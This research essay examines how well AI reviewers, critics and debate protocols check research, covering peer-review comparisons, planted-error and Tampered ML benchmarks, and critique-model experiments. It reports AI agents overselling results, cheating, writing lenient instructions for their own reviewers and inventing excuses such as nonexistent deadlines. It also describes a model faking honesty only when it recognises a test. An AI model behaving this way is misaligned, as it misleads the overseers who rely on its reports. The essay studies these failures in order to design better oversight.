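Tests with planted errors show what an AI reviewer misses, but not whether a human expert would have done better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve drafts before journal submission. Ten manuscripts had two human reviews, making 134 in total. These reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 manuscript authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

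In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged the AI and human reviews in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in up to seven areas, including methods, weaknesses and sources.

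EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review written with web search beat the expert review in 132 of 134 pairs, and the other two had no consistent winner. Three former journal editors, who did not know how the reviews had been produced, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. A separate check of AI reviews written without tools found that 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims were incorrect (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 for the human reviews (16%).

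To test whether an AI judge simply prefers AI prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their advantage, according to *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026). The editors' verdict is weaker support than it looks, because they had not read the manuscripts and could not tell whether a persuasive criticism was true. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays further objections: a language model devised the areas of comparison, almost all the papers were quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects.

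The lower rate of incorrect claims is more useful evidence for checker design because it concerns truth rather than preference. But a claim counted as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so false statements about other research could go uncounted.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The Harvard study used a more recent model and better human reviews than most such studies, so it deserves more weight in judging how useful AI comments are now.

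It did not test whether authors' revisions improved their papers, or whether the reviews would have led an editor to the right decision. The rapidPeer guidelines tell reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough to publish.

### From a good review to a correct decision

Turner says peer review has two jobs, helping authors improve a paper and helping editors decide what to publish, and he thinks King and Worthington's results bear only on the first. An automated pipeline needs both kinds of help. Useful comments let a generator repair its report, but the share of accepted reports that are wrong depends on the checker's decisions. A thorough, polite review with only accurate comments can still miss an error that invalidates the result.

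In a study by Fang and colleagues, experienced reviewers in blind comparisons preferred ProReviewer's reviews to those of every competing system on three of four measures of quality. Yet on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error, ProReviewer found only 27% of the errors. It had recorded some of the missed errors in its log but left them out of the review. Similarly, the AAAI-26 system's significance stage caught 53% of errors about a paper's significance, but the final review mentioned only 45%. A developer should therefore keep an AI reviewer's working notes and base the decision on them as well as on the finished review.

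The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI system found 64% of 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference, compared with 43% for a single request to a model. In 5,834 survey responses, conference participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues.

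Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their assessment of the paper. Respondents may not be typical. The pilot showed that AI review is practical at this scale, but it replaced no human reviewers, so it provides no evidence that the time they spend can be cut safely.

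AI reviewers' recommendations to accept or reject a paper vary widely between models. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all of them, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference itself had accepted fewer than 25%. That rate is not the right target for a checker, because a conference with limited places rejects many sound papers. But a checker that accepts everything is no help in finding flawed papers.

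Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found the opposite tendency when four current models reviewed 200 articles already published in leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of their reviews, with individual models ranging from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws.

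A checker lowers the share of accepted results that are wrong only if it rejects wrong results at a higher rate than sound ones. In the formula for that share, the checker's effect depends entirely on the ratio m/(1 − f), where m is the chance of accepting a wrong result and 1 − f is the chance of accepting a sound one. A checker that rejects three-quarters of all results, whether sound or wrong, has a ratio of 1, so it discards most of the research and leaves the proportion of errors unchanged.

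Verdicts also depend on wording unrelated to the research. *No. 034* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, summarises an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim with four models and 200 published papers. Adding one sentence saying that the manuscript had already been revised once raised the overall acceptance rate for the same papers from 4% to 18%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate from 15.5% to 68.5%.

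If those papers were sound, the sentence cut that model's false alarm rate from 84.5% to 31.5%. We can't tell from the acceptance rates alone whether it would also have let through more flawed papers. To find out, a developer would have to run clean and altered copies of the same reports under each prompt and compare the verdicts. The developer should also keep such remarks out of what the checker reads, because a generator rewarded for acceptance could learn to describe every report as a revision.

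### What the comments cost in human time

If a person has to read the comments, the earlier figure of nine and a half minutes per criticism gives a rough idea of the cost. CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) has published figures for three public AI reviewers on a set of 78 papers, from which the cost of reading them follows:

| Reviewer | Comments per paper | Share judged valid | Minutes to assess them all | Of which on invalid comments |
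|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 45 | 2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 105 | 42 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 177 | 75 |

An expert would need almost three hours to go through the longest of these lists, compared with the four hours assumed for checking the whole result by hand. The share of invalid comments is far higher than for the Stanford reviewer, where Zubeldia and colleagues found that fewer than 9% of comments were clearly false. The papers differed, and the stricter benchmark presumably also penalises comments that are true but trivial or poorly supported.

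Litvak's best system would take even more expert time to supervise. Assessing its 512 comments on ten papers would take 81 hours, or about eight hours a paper. Each planted error cost four cents to find, but picking it out from the other comments would take an expert more than an hour. Pooling all eleven systems would produce about 3,600 comments across the ten papers, which would take 58 hours per paper to read before anyone removed the duplicates. Scientists who were only sorting comments, and not rating each one carefully for a study, would work faster, but they would have to be many times faster for pooling to be practical.

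Most of the time spent on an AI reviewer's comments can go to ones that are not false. At the same rate, Skepthical's 99 comments on the clean machine learning papers would take about an hour per paper, with less than three minutes of that spent on the four that were clearly false. Ranking comments by whether they could change the conclusion would save more time than making them more accurate, and respondents to the AAAI-26 survey named this kind of prioritising as a weakness. Shortening the list is cruder because it also removes valid criticisms. CMU's reviewer best balanced precision and coverage when it was allowed up to 15 comments.

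A pipeline can spare people from reading the comments by sending them straight back to the generator, which revises the report and resubmits it. False alarms then waste computing time instead of human time. But the generator may keep revising until the reviewer stops objecting, whether or not the research has improved. King and Worthington suggest that journals let authors revise against a published prompt, and that the editor then run a second AI review with a private one. This safeguard would also suit a laboratory.

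### How far this carries over to alignment papers

Most empirical alignment papers are written like machine learning papers, so the machine learning half of Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark is the closest evidence available. The best AI reviewer caught about 90% of planted errors in numbers and mathematics, and slightly under 60% of misused citations. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 papers, but they are good enough to justify giving AI reviewers the routine checking of arithmetic, internal consistency and references, provided a program tests the mathematical errors they report before anyone acts on them.

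The benchmark does not cover missing controls, the adequacy of experiments or the interpretation of results, and many alignment claims succeed or fail on these points. An error planted in one passage also tends to contradict the rest of the paper, whereas an agent that chose a poor test of honesty and reported it faithfully would produce a consistent paper with a wrong conclusion. Litvak's material is closer to alignment research because psychologists also infer hidden traits from behaviour, and the errors in his test included measures that did not fit the concept being studied. But he used only ten papers and did not measure false positives.

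None of these studies used reports from a generator that had been trained or repeatedly revised to satisfy an AI reviewer. The errors that survive that training or revision will be the ones the reviewer is worst at finding, as Bowkis and colleagues argue in the case of human approval. AI reviewers are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of the errors in automated research than of the randomly planted errors in these studies.

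A developer could better estimate the reviewer's detection rate by planting errors in its own agents' reports, including omissions such as deleting the number of seeds tried. If an expert needed half an hour to design and confirm each error, 100 errors would take 50 hours. Spread over the 10,000 candidates in the earlier example, that is less than half a minute per verified result. The developer would need to repeat the test even if only the reviewer's prompt changed, because a new prompt can shift the detection rate by tens of percentage points.

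## AI reviewers that judge whether an experiment supports its claim

A report can have consistent numbers, accurate citations and working code even though its experiment would have given the same result if the claim were false. A reviewer that only looks for errors will pass such a report. To reject it, the reviewer has to judge validity, meaning whether the experiment is good evidence for the claim.

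An experiment can fail to support its claim in several ways. A comparison is confounded if something else changes along with the thing under test, as when a team tries a new training method and switches to better data at the same time. The metric may also not match the claim. For example, counting how often a model says it is unsure does not measure whether it is honest. An evaluation is circular if the system under test helps determine its own score. Anthropic risked this when it was short of time and used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model. According to a comment by Peter Wildeford in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it.

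### An honesty test that the model recognises

Suppose an agent develops a training method to make a model more honest. It writes 1,000 prompts that each give the model a reason to lie. The model lies on 300 of them before training and on 40 afterwards, so the agent reports that its method cuts lying from 30% to 4%. But most of the prompts have the same artificial layout, and the trained model can recognise 900 of them as tests.

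| Prompts | Number | Lies before training | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable as tests | 900 | 270 | 10 |
| Indistinguishable from ordinary use | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 40 |

The method changed nothing on prompts that look like ordinary use. The model has learned to behave well only when it is being tested. Every figure in the report is correct, and anyone who reran the code would get the same 40 lies. To object, an expert would have to ask whether the model could tell that it was in a test, which the report never mentions. Developers worry about this, and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 discusses evaluation awareness in arguing that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment.

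The same question arises for the ten benchmarked failures that Anthropic gave its automated researchers. A method that nearly eliminates deception on a benchmark may reduce it much less elsewhere.

### How Tampered ML was built

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) measures how well models make such judgements. Its benchmark has 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contains the design of a real experiment from a published machine learning paper and a copy of that design with a single methodological flaw.

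The experiments came from 981 of the more highly rated papers at three leading conferences between 2024 and 2026. For each experiment, a language model listed the setup, data, procedure, metrics and controls, and marked anything the paper left out as unspecified. Several model calls then voted on whether the list matched the paper, and whether a prose version matched the list. A model then planned a flaw and, in a separate step, edited it into the design, so that the original and flawed versions would differ in method and not in style. A typical design is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text.

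AI checkers discarded a pair if a repair attempt failed to fix any of these problems:

- The altered detail matched another experiment in the same paper.
- A single experiment could satisfy both descriptions.
- A reader would need the original paper to see the flaw.
- The wording gave away which design was the altered one.

The researchers also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, so the flaws in those left are harder to spot than a random selection would be. Confounded comparisons make up about a fifth of the remaining flaws. Another category is the "blocked mechanism", where the altered setup removes the situation in which the method would help. Data leakage, a well-known fault in machine learning, accounts for only 2.8%.

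**Human validation.** Because models both wrote and screened the flaws, Ebadian and colleagues recruited 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to examine 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each validator first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. Validators accepted 166 of the 210 pairs. The sample overrepresented pairs that the strongest models had failed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%).

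In most of the rejected cases, the validator agreed that the method had changed but judged that the new version was a legitimate alternative or that the concern depended on unstated assumptions. Some such disagreement is unavoidable on a fuzzy task.

In the blind first step, validators chose the original 59% of the time and the flawed copy 35% of the time, even though the software highlighted the differences. The researchers caution against treating these rates as a measure of human skill, because the pairs were unusually hard and the step was mainly preparation for the second. Still, they are another reason to doubt that an expert audit would catch every design flaw.

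### Choosing between two designs

Each model saw every pair twice, once with the original first and once with it second. It scored a point only if it chose the original both times. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of choosing the original each time, so it scores 25% on average. A model that always picks the first design scores zero, although it would get 50% if each presentation counted separately.

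The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored about 78% to 79%. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the items, and the researchers substituted Opus 5's answers for those. Counting the refusals as errors lowers Fable 5's score to 73.5%. The highest score a reviewer could expect is probably below 100%. If the 14% of pairs that are invalid have no right answer, a flawless reviewer who guessed on them would score about 90%.

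Many of the errors depended on the order in which the two designs were presented. Opus 4.6 was right in 66% of individual presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice changed with the order on almost half the pairs. To check whether the correct answers on those pairs were lucky guesses, Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare Opus 4.6's reasoning with the description of the planted flaw. Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of these cases. It could therefore detect the flaw, but it often accepted the same flaw when the order was reversed. Models were usually right when the original design came first, and the researchers don't know why.

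The published scores imply that Opus 5 changes its choice on between a sixth and a fifth of pairs when the order is reversed, and that when its two answers agree, they are right at least 93% of the time. A team choosing between two versions of a proposal could run the comparison in both orders and send an expert only the pairs where the answers conflict.

### Judging one design at a time

A pipeline usually gives the checker a single design, without a sound version to compare it to. When two designs differ in 2% of their words, a reviewer can tell where to look by comparing them. To prevent this, the researchers took 1,000 of the pairs and had models rate each design separately, three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. A pair counted as correct if the original had the higher average rating, and a tie counted as half, so random ratings would score 50% on average.

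| Model | Pair, right in both orders | Pair, each order counted separately | Designs rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 78% | 86–88% | 68.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 43% | 66% | about 62% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |

When models judged designs separately, Opus 5 was again the best, with Gemini 3.1 Pro just behind at 67.6%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than on pairs, counting each order separately. Giving the reviewer a detailed rubric for each item did not close the gap. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the score for judging pairs correctly in both orders rose by 35 points, but the score on separate designs rose by only about seven. Much of the apparent progress came from becoming less sensitive to order, which doesn't help a checker that sees one design.

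Even the 68.8% overstates how well the model would work as a checker, because it only had to rate a sound design above a flawed copy of the same design. A real checker needs one cut-off for all designs. As a rough estimate, if ratings of sound and flawed designs follow two bell curves of equal width, and Opus 5 would rank a random sound design above a random flawed one 68.8% of the time, the centres of the curves are about 0.7 standard deviations apart. With the cut-off set to reject 10% of sound designs, the checker would then pass about 72% of flawed ones.

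In the earlier example of 100 candidates, 32% of the accepted results would then be wrong after a 10% audit, compared with 38% if the developer accepted everything and did the same audit. The true miss rate could be lower because the benchmark leaves out easy flaws. It could be higher because unrelated designs differ in many ways besides the flaw, which would make a single cut-off less accurate. Either way, a soundness score from one reviewer is weak grounds for accepting an experiment.

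Other studies are more encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes a test in which several models read a published paper on recognising gestures for rescue drones, and each independently pointed out data leakage. However, the test covered only that one paper, and by the study's own account the flaw was not subtle. In biomedicine, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models rated the strength of evidence in cancer research much as experts did, with Gemini 2.5 slightly lenient and GPT-5 slightly strict. That is reassuring about calibration, but a reviewer can agree with experts about the general strength of a literature and still miss a design choice that invalidates a particular experiment.

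### Why models accept flaws they have noticed

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning from cases where a model chose the flawed design. They often found a description of the flaw followed by an excuse for it.

One error was to mistake detail for rigour. In one case, the image captions in the flawed design leaked some of the answers. The model identified the leak but still rated this design higher because it disclosed the leak, while the original did not specify the procedure. Another error was to mistake convention for validity. One model rated a flawed design higher because it followed common practice in the field, and marked down the original as less standard. Models also repeated the flawed design's justification as if it were evidence.

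The model sometimes contradicted itself when the order of the two designs changed. For example, one altered design excluded failed runs from its win rate. The model called this exclusion a red flag when the original design came first, but praised it for isolating the effect of interest when the original came second. In other cases, the model criticised both designs but did not identify which criticism mattered most. Less often, it relied on a false memory of the original paper.

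In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often raised concerns about the integrity of fabricated papers and still recommended accepting them. Those models are now old, but the newer ones in Tampered ML make a milder version of the same mistake. This is a problem for automated research because a generator can learn to satisfy such a reviewer by adding procedural detail and appeals to common practice, without improving the experiment.

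Longer reasoning helped every model the researchers tested at different settings, with diminishing returns. Using a better model helped more, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most of the others at their best.

### Telling the reviewer which flaw to seek

The researchers also gave Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro extra help on 896 pairs of designs that at least one of three strong models had failed. Both models scored higher when told that one design contained a flaw and asked which one. Naming the category of flaw as well, such as "data leakage", produced the largest further gain. In a separate variant, the models received written critiques of both designs, sorted by severity, without being told that anyone had tampered with either. The critiques also helped, especially for Opus 4.7, which did best with all the aids combined. Gemini gained nothing more once it had been given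 the category.

A developer doesn't know in advance which flaw a design has, but it can run a separate review for each of the benchmark's eight categories, which takes little human time. However, running more reviews raises the chance of a false alarm. If each review wrongly objected to 5% of sound designs, and these mistakes were independent, 34% of sound designs would receive at least one false objection. Every pair in Tampered ML contained a planted flaw, so the gains don't show how often a reviewer with these instructions would report a flaw that isn't there.

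An AI reviewer prompted to look for a specific flaw will probably sometimes report one that isn't there. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a commenter who runs an AI security company says that when models find no real vulnerability, they report non-issues, such as missing authentication on a service that was never meant to have any. Developers should therefore test each targeted prompt on sound designs too. They should also require the reviewer to state how the flaw would change the result, so that an expert has a specific claim to confirm or dismiss.

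### Reviewers persuaded by another model's write-up

No one in Tampered ML was trying to persuade the reviewer. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, describes using AI agents on long, difficult projects and having other AI agents review the work. His account is based mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

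Greenblatt found that the agents oversold their work, skipped the harder parts and sometimes cheated without making this clear. A separate copy of the model, told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions, gave a reasonable picture in simple cases but was less reliable on harder projects. When the working agent launched the reviewer itself, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a much gentler review. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a general habit of playing down problems, learned in training, rather than a plan to deceive.

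Write-ups also misled reviewers that had proper instructions. Occasionally a reviewer accepted a result even though Greenblatt had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had committed. If a reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent might call it a documented limitation, leave it for future work or cite a nonexistent deadline. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. Runs in which the agent cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress. This is a particular problem for a pipeline that runs many agents and keeps the highest-rated result.

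In one project, several agents worked in parallel to raise a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to describe and merge their approaches. One approach was blatantly cheating. The merging model described it without clearly flagging the cheating, and he spent time tuning the combination before he found out. When he asked about cheating, the model confirmed it at once. Similarly, an agent showed him a sample from a new dataset as though it were fine. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately named a critical fault, which was that each question already contained part of its answer.

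Greenblatt's prompts and extra reviews solved roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of another. They depended on his judgement about what was going wrong, so his time should be counted in the resources needed for each verified result. He also noticed that reviewers judged a project less well when the agents running it had used regular reviews to guide their work, even if the final review was somewhat different in kind.

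All of this is one researcher's experience. He gives few counts and had no control group, and he notes that his projects are harder and more autonomous than most. But alignment research done by agents would also be hard and autonomous, so his experience is more relevant here than typical use would be.

### Replies from laboratory staff, and later models

An employee of an AI laboratory replied that the essay had made them think current models were more misaligned than they had believed, though they thought Greenblatt's way of working brought out the behaviour more than most uses do. They mainly objected to how alarming the misalignment was made out to be, because they thought the models follow crude habits from training and do not scheme, which makes the problem easier to detect and measure than many people had feared. They also said that models generally admit mistakes when asked directly.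 Greenblatt agreed, but was less sure that models never take steps to hide mistakes. The employee also said that current AIs are not aligned enough to automate alignment research, so the two disagree less about checking than about what the evidence implies about worse kinds of misalignment.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI broadly agreed with the employee. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he had argued that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes.

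Greenblatt put the chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, on tasks equally demanding for the models of the time. He expected it to persist on tasks where experts often disagree. Later models have improved in some respects. One commenter reported that Opus 4.7, released days after the essay, was better at finishing whole tasks. Anthropic says that Opus 5 checks its own work better, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* relays the company's advice to drop verification instructions written for older models, because they make Opus 5 check too much. In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it an excellent subagent that sometimes needs another model or a person to keep it on track.

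Another commenter cited a less reassuring case from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Mythos Preview had never started a subtask. When the user asked about the delay, the model made up technical details and said that checking would slow the work down. Someone noted in reply that the documented cases came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one. None of these reports measures how often a reviewer built on a recent model accepts a misleading write-up, so Greenblatt's concern remains open for current models.

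### Who writes the instructions, and what the reviewer sees

The agent under review should have no part in setting up the review. A person should write the instructions, and the pipeline should launch the reviewer automatically with the same text each time. If agents need to call reviewers for feedback while they work, the developer should give those reviews no weight when deciding whether to accept the work. The instructions should name specific kinds of flaw and cheating, since both Greenblatt's experience and the Tampered ML experiments suggest that reviewers miss too much when asked only for general criticism.

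The reviewer should first see the claim, stated in a sentence or two, along with the design, code, logs and raw outputs. It should see the generator's explanation of why the experiment is convincing only after recording a verdict. The explanation is still needed because there may be a good reason for an odd choice, such as leaving out failed runs. But if it turns a rejection into an acceptance, an expert should look at the case. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement, and a developer could do so with little effort by adding persuasive but empty justifications to designs with known flaws.

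At the end of each run, the pipeline should also ask the generator whether it completed every instruction and whether any part of the result came from a shortcut, because models that disclosed nothing unprompted often answered such questions truthfully. Developers should avoid rewarding agents for reassuring answers.

For the honesty test, a targeted instruction might be to look for any way the model could distinguish the test prompts from ordinary use, and to recalculate the result without the prompts it could recognise as tests. Writing this instruction requires already knowing that honesty tests can fail in this way. The instructions can be reused, so writing them adds little work per result in a large batch, though experts would have to extend the list whenever an audit turned up a new kind of flaw.

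## Critique models and debate

The models tested on Tampered ML often noticed a flaw in an experiment and then excused it. One remedy is to use different systems to find flaws and to judge the work. A *critique model*, or critic, looks for faults in another model's output and reports them to a judge, which can be a person or a model and which accepts or rejects the work. *Debate* extends this process by having two models argue for opposing answers before the judge decides.

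Critique models and debate could each save human hours, either by letting an AI judge make the decision or by helping a human judge decide faster. Most experiments measure whether judges become more accurate, and few measure how long judging takes.

### Critics that help human raters

The early experiments used people as judges. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise short summaries. Paid raters found about 50% more faults in summaries when they were shown eight of the model's critiques than when they worked alone. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead, and raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The share of the raters' criticisms that the writers considered valid hardly changed (71% with help, 73% without), so the raters were not just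 accepting whatever the model suggested.

The help did not save time. Raters who saw the critiques took slightly longer, because they had more faults to write down.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic based on GPT-4 to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors hid bugs in programs ChatGPT had written, and the critic caught many more of them than other contractors did, although those contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater with access to the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of these answers that severely.

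But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and it raised more trivial complaints than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more imaginary ones. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) replaced the human judge with an AI model weaker than the one it was judging. The stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, in a separate role as critic, said whether it agreed. Because the critic could agree, it did not have to invent objections to correct answers. After two rounds of speeches, the judge ruled on whether the solution was correct.

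The researchers compared this with *consultancy*, in which the stronger model argues for its solution with no critic. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Both sets of problems have known answers, so the researchers could grade the judge.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages one F1 score for correct solutions and another for wrong ones. The score for correct solutions combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Averaging the two scores penalises a judge that accepts everything. If 60% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

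The last two columns of the table come from a review of the judges' written reasoning. They give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
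| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairs and made no significant difference in the last two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure.

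In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. In the earlier example of 100 candidates, cutting the checker's miss rate from 30% to 20% would lower the share of accepted candidates that are wrong from 17% to 12%, and human hours per verified result would stay at about 0.4. The benefit over a judge that reads only the answer could be smaller, because one-sided advocacy makes judges more inclined to agree.

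Most of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, judges in the three successful pairs still reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of items. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate did not help as much, so the extra computing does not explain the benefit. A developer that needs one verdict per result can therefore ask for a single independent critique instead of a full debate.

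### Two conditions to test before use

The judge's own ability does not explain which pairs improved. Gemini 3 Flash benefited even though it can solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the smaller gpt-oss model can solve 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. Having a stronger model that was better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough either, since this was true of all five pairs.

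According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone. The judges in those pairs also checked much less once they had a critique, and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony.

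A developer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic:

1. Take a set of results whose correctness is known. Have the judge label each one without a critique, and have the critic label them separately. The critic should do clearly better.
2. Give the judge the critiques and read a sample of its verdicts. It should rerun a calculation or try a counterexample before siding with either model.

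The first step needs a fairly large set. With 200 results, if the critic and judge disagreed on 30% of them, a measured 10-point lead in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The set could consist of 100 sound reports and 100 with planted errors. This would take the 50 expert hours estimated earlier, plus time to confirm that the first 100 are sound.

This test is a hypothesis based on five pairs of models. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the data cannot show whether meeting only one would help. Like any test on known results, it works best on crisp tasks.

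In the successful pairs, the judges scored within three points of the critic, so a developer could have got nearly the same accuracy by using the critic's verdict directly. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that the developer may have better grounds to trust it, for example because it is an older model with a long record of use. That reason holds only if the judge checks the critic's claims, because relying on a judge that just follows the critic amounts to trusting the critic.

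### What debate promises in theory

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe it as a way to help a human judge choose a good answer when people cannot easily evaluate an AI system's solution. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so the honest side has the advantage.

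Chess shows why an opponent might help. To check the claim that White can force a win from some position, a judge working alone would have to consider every reply to every move. If one expert plays White and another plays Black, the judge only has to see who wins a single game. If both play perfectly, the result shows whether the claim is true.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed debaters of unlimited ability and a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone.

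### Arguments too long to check

A dishonest debater can exploit the fact that real opponents are imperfect. Suppose a model defends a false claim with an argument of 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and nobody can tell which one. The opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but have no specific fault to show the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Alignment research is vulnerable to it because an argument that a model is safe may combine dozens of tests and assumptions, each reasonable by itself.

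*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the fault. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

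In the 100-step argument, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being right. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole argument only a 37% chance. To defend the argument, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are too low, which it cannot do if it has no more information than the estimator about where the fault lies. The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, and the evidence in a research report is often correlated.

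The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. This guarantee depends on a stability assumption, roughly that small changes in the estimates do not reverse the final answer. A safety case that relies on one barely convincing experiment might not satisfy that assumption.

### How much of a debate a judge has to read

The classical results limit the judge's computing time but not the human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of that effort called debate query complexity. It is the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no facts) that a judge must read from the problem and the transcript to be sure of reaching the right verdict. The transcript can be any length.

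The method that keeps this number low is cross-examination. One debater writes out a whole computation, including the result of every elementary step. The other either accepts it or names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, looks up its two inputs and its claimed output, and checks only that. If the computation has s steps, giving the number of one step takes about log₂(s) bits, and the three values add three more:

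bits to read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The judge must therefore read 43 bits for a computation with a trillion steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size are essentially all the problems that debate can settle efficiently. They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of an input of length n, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits.

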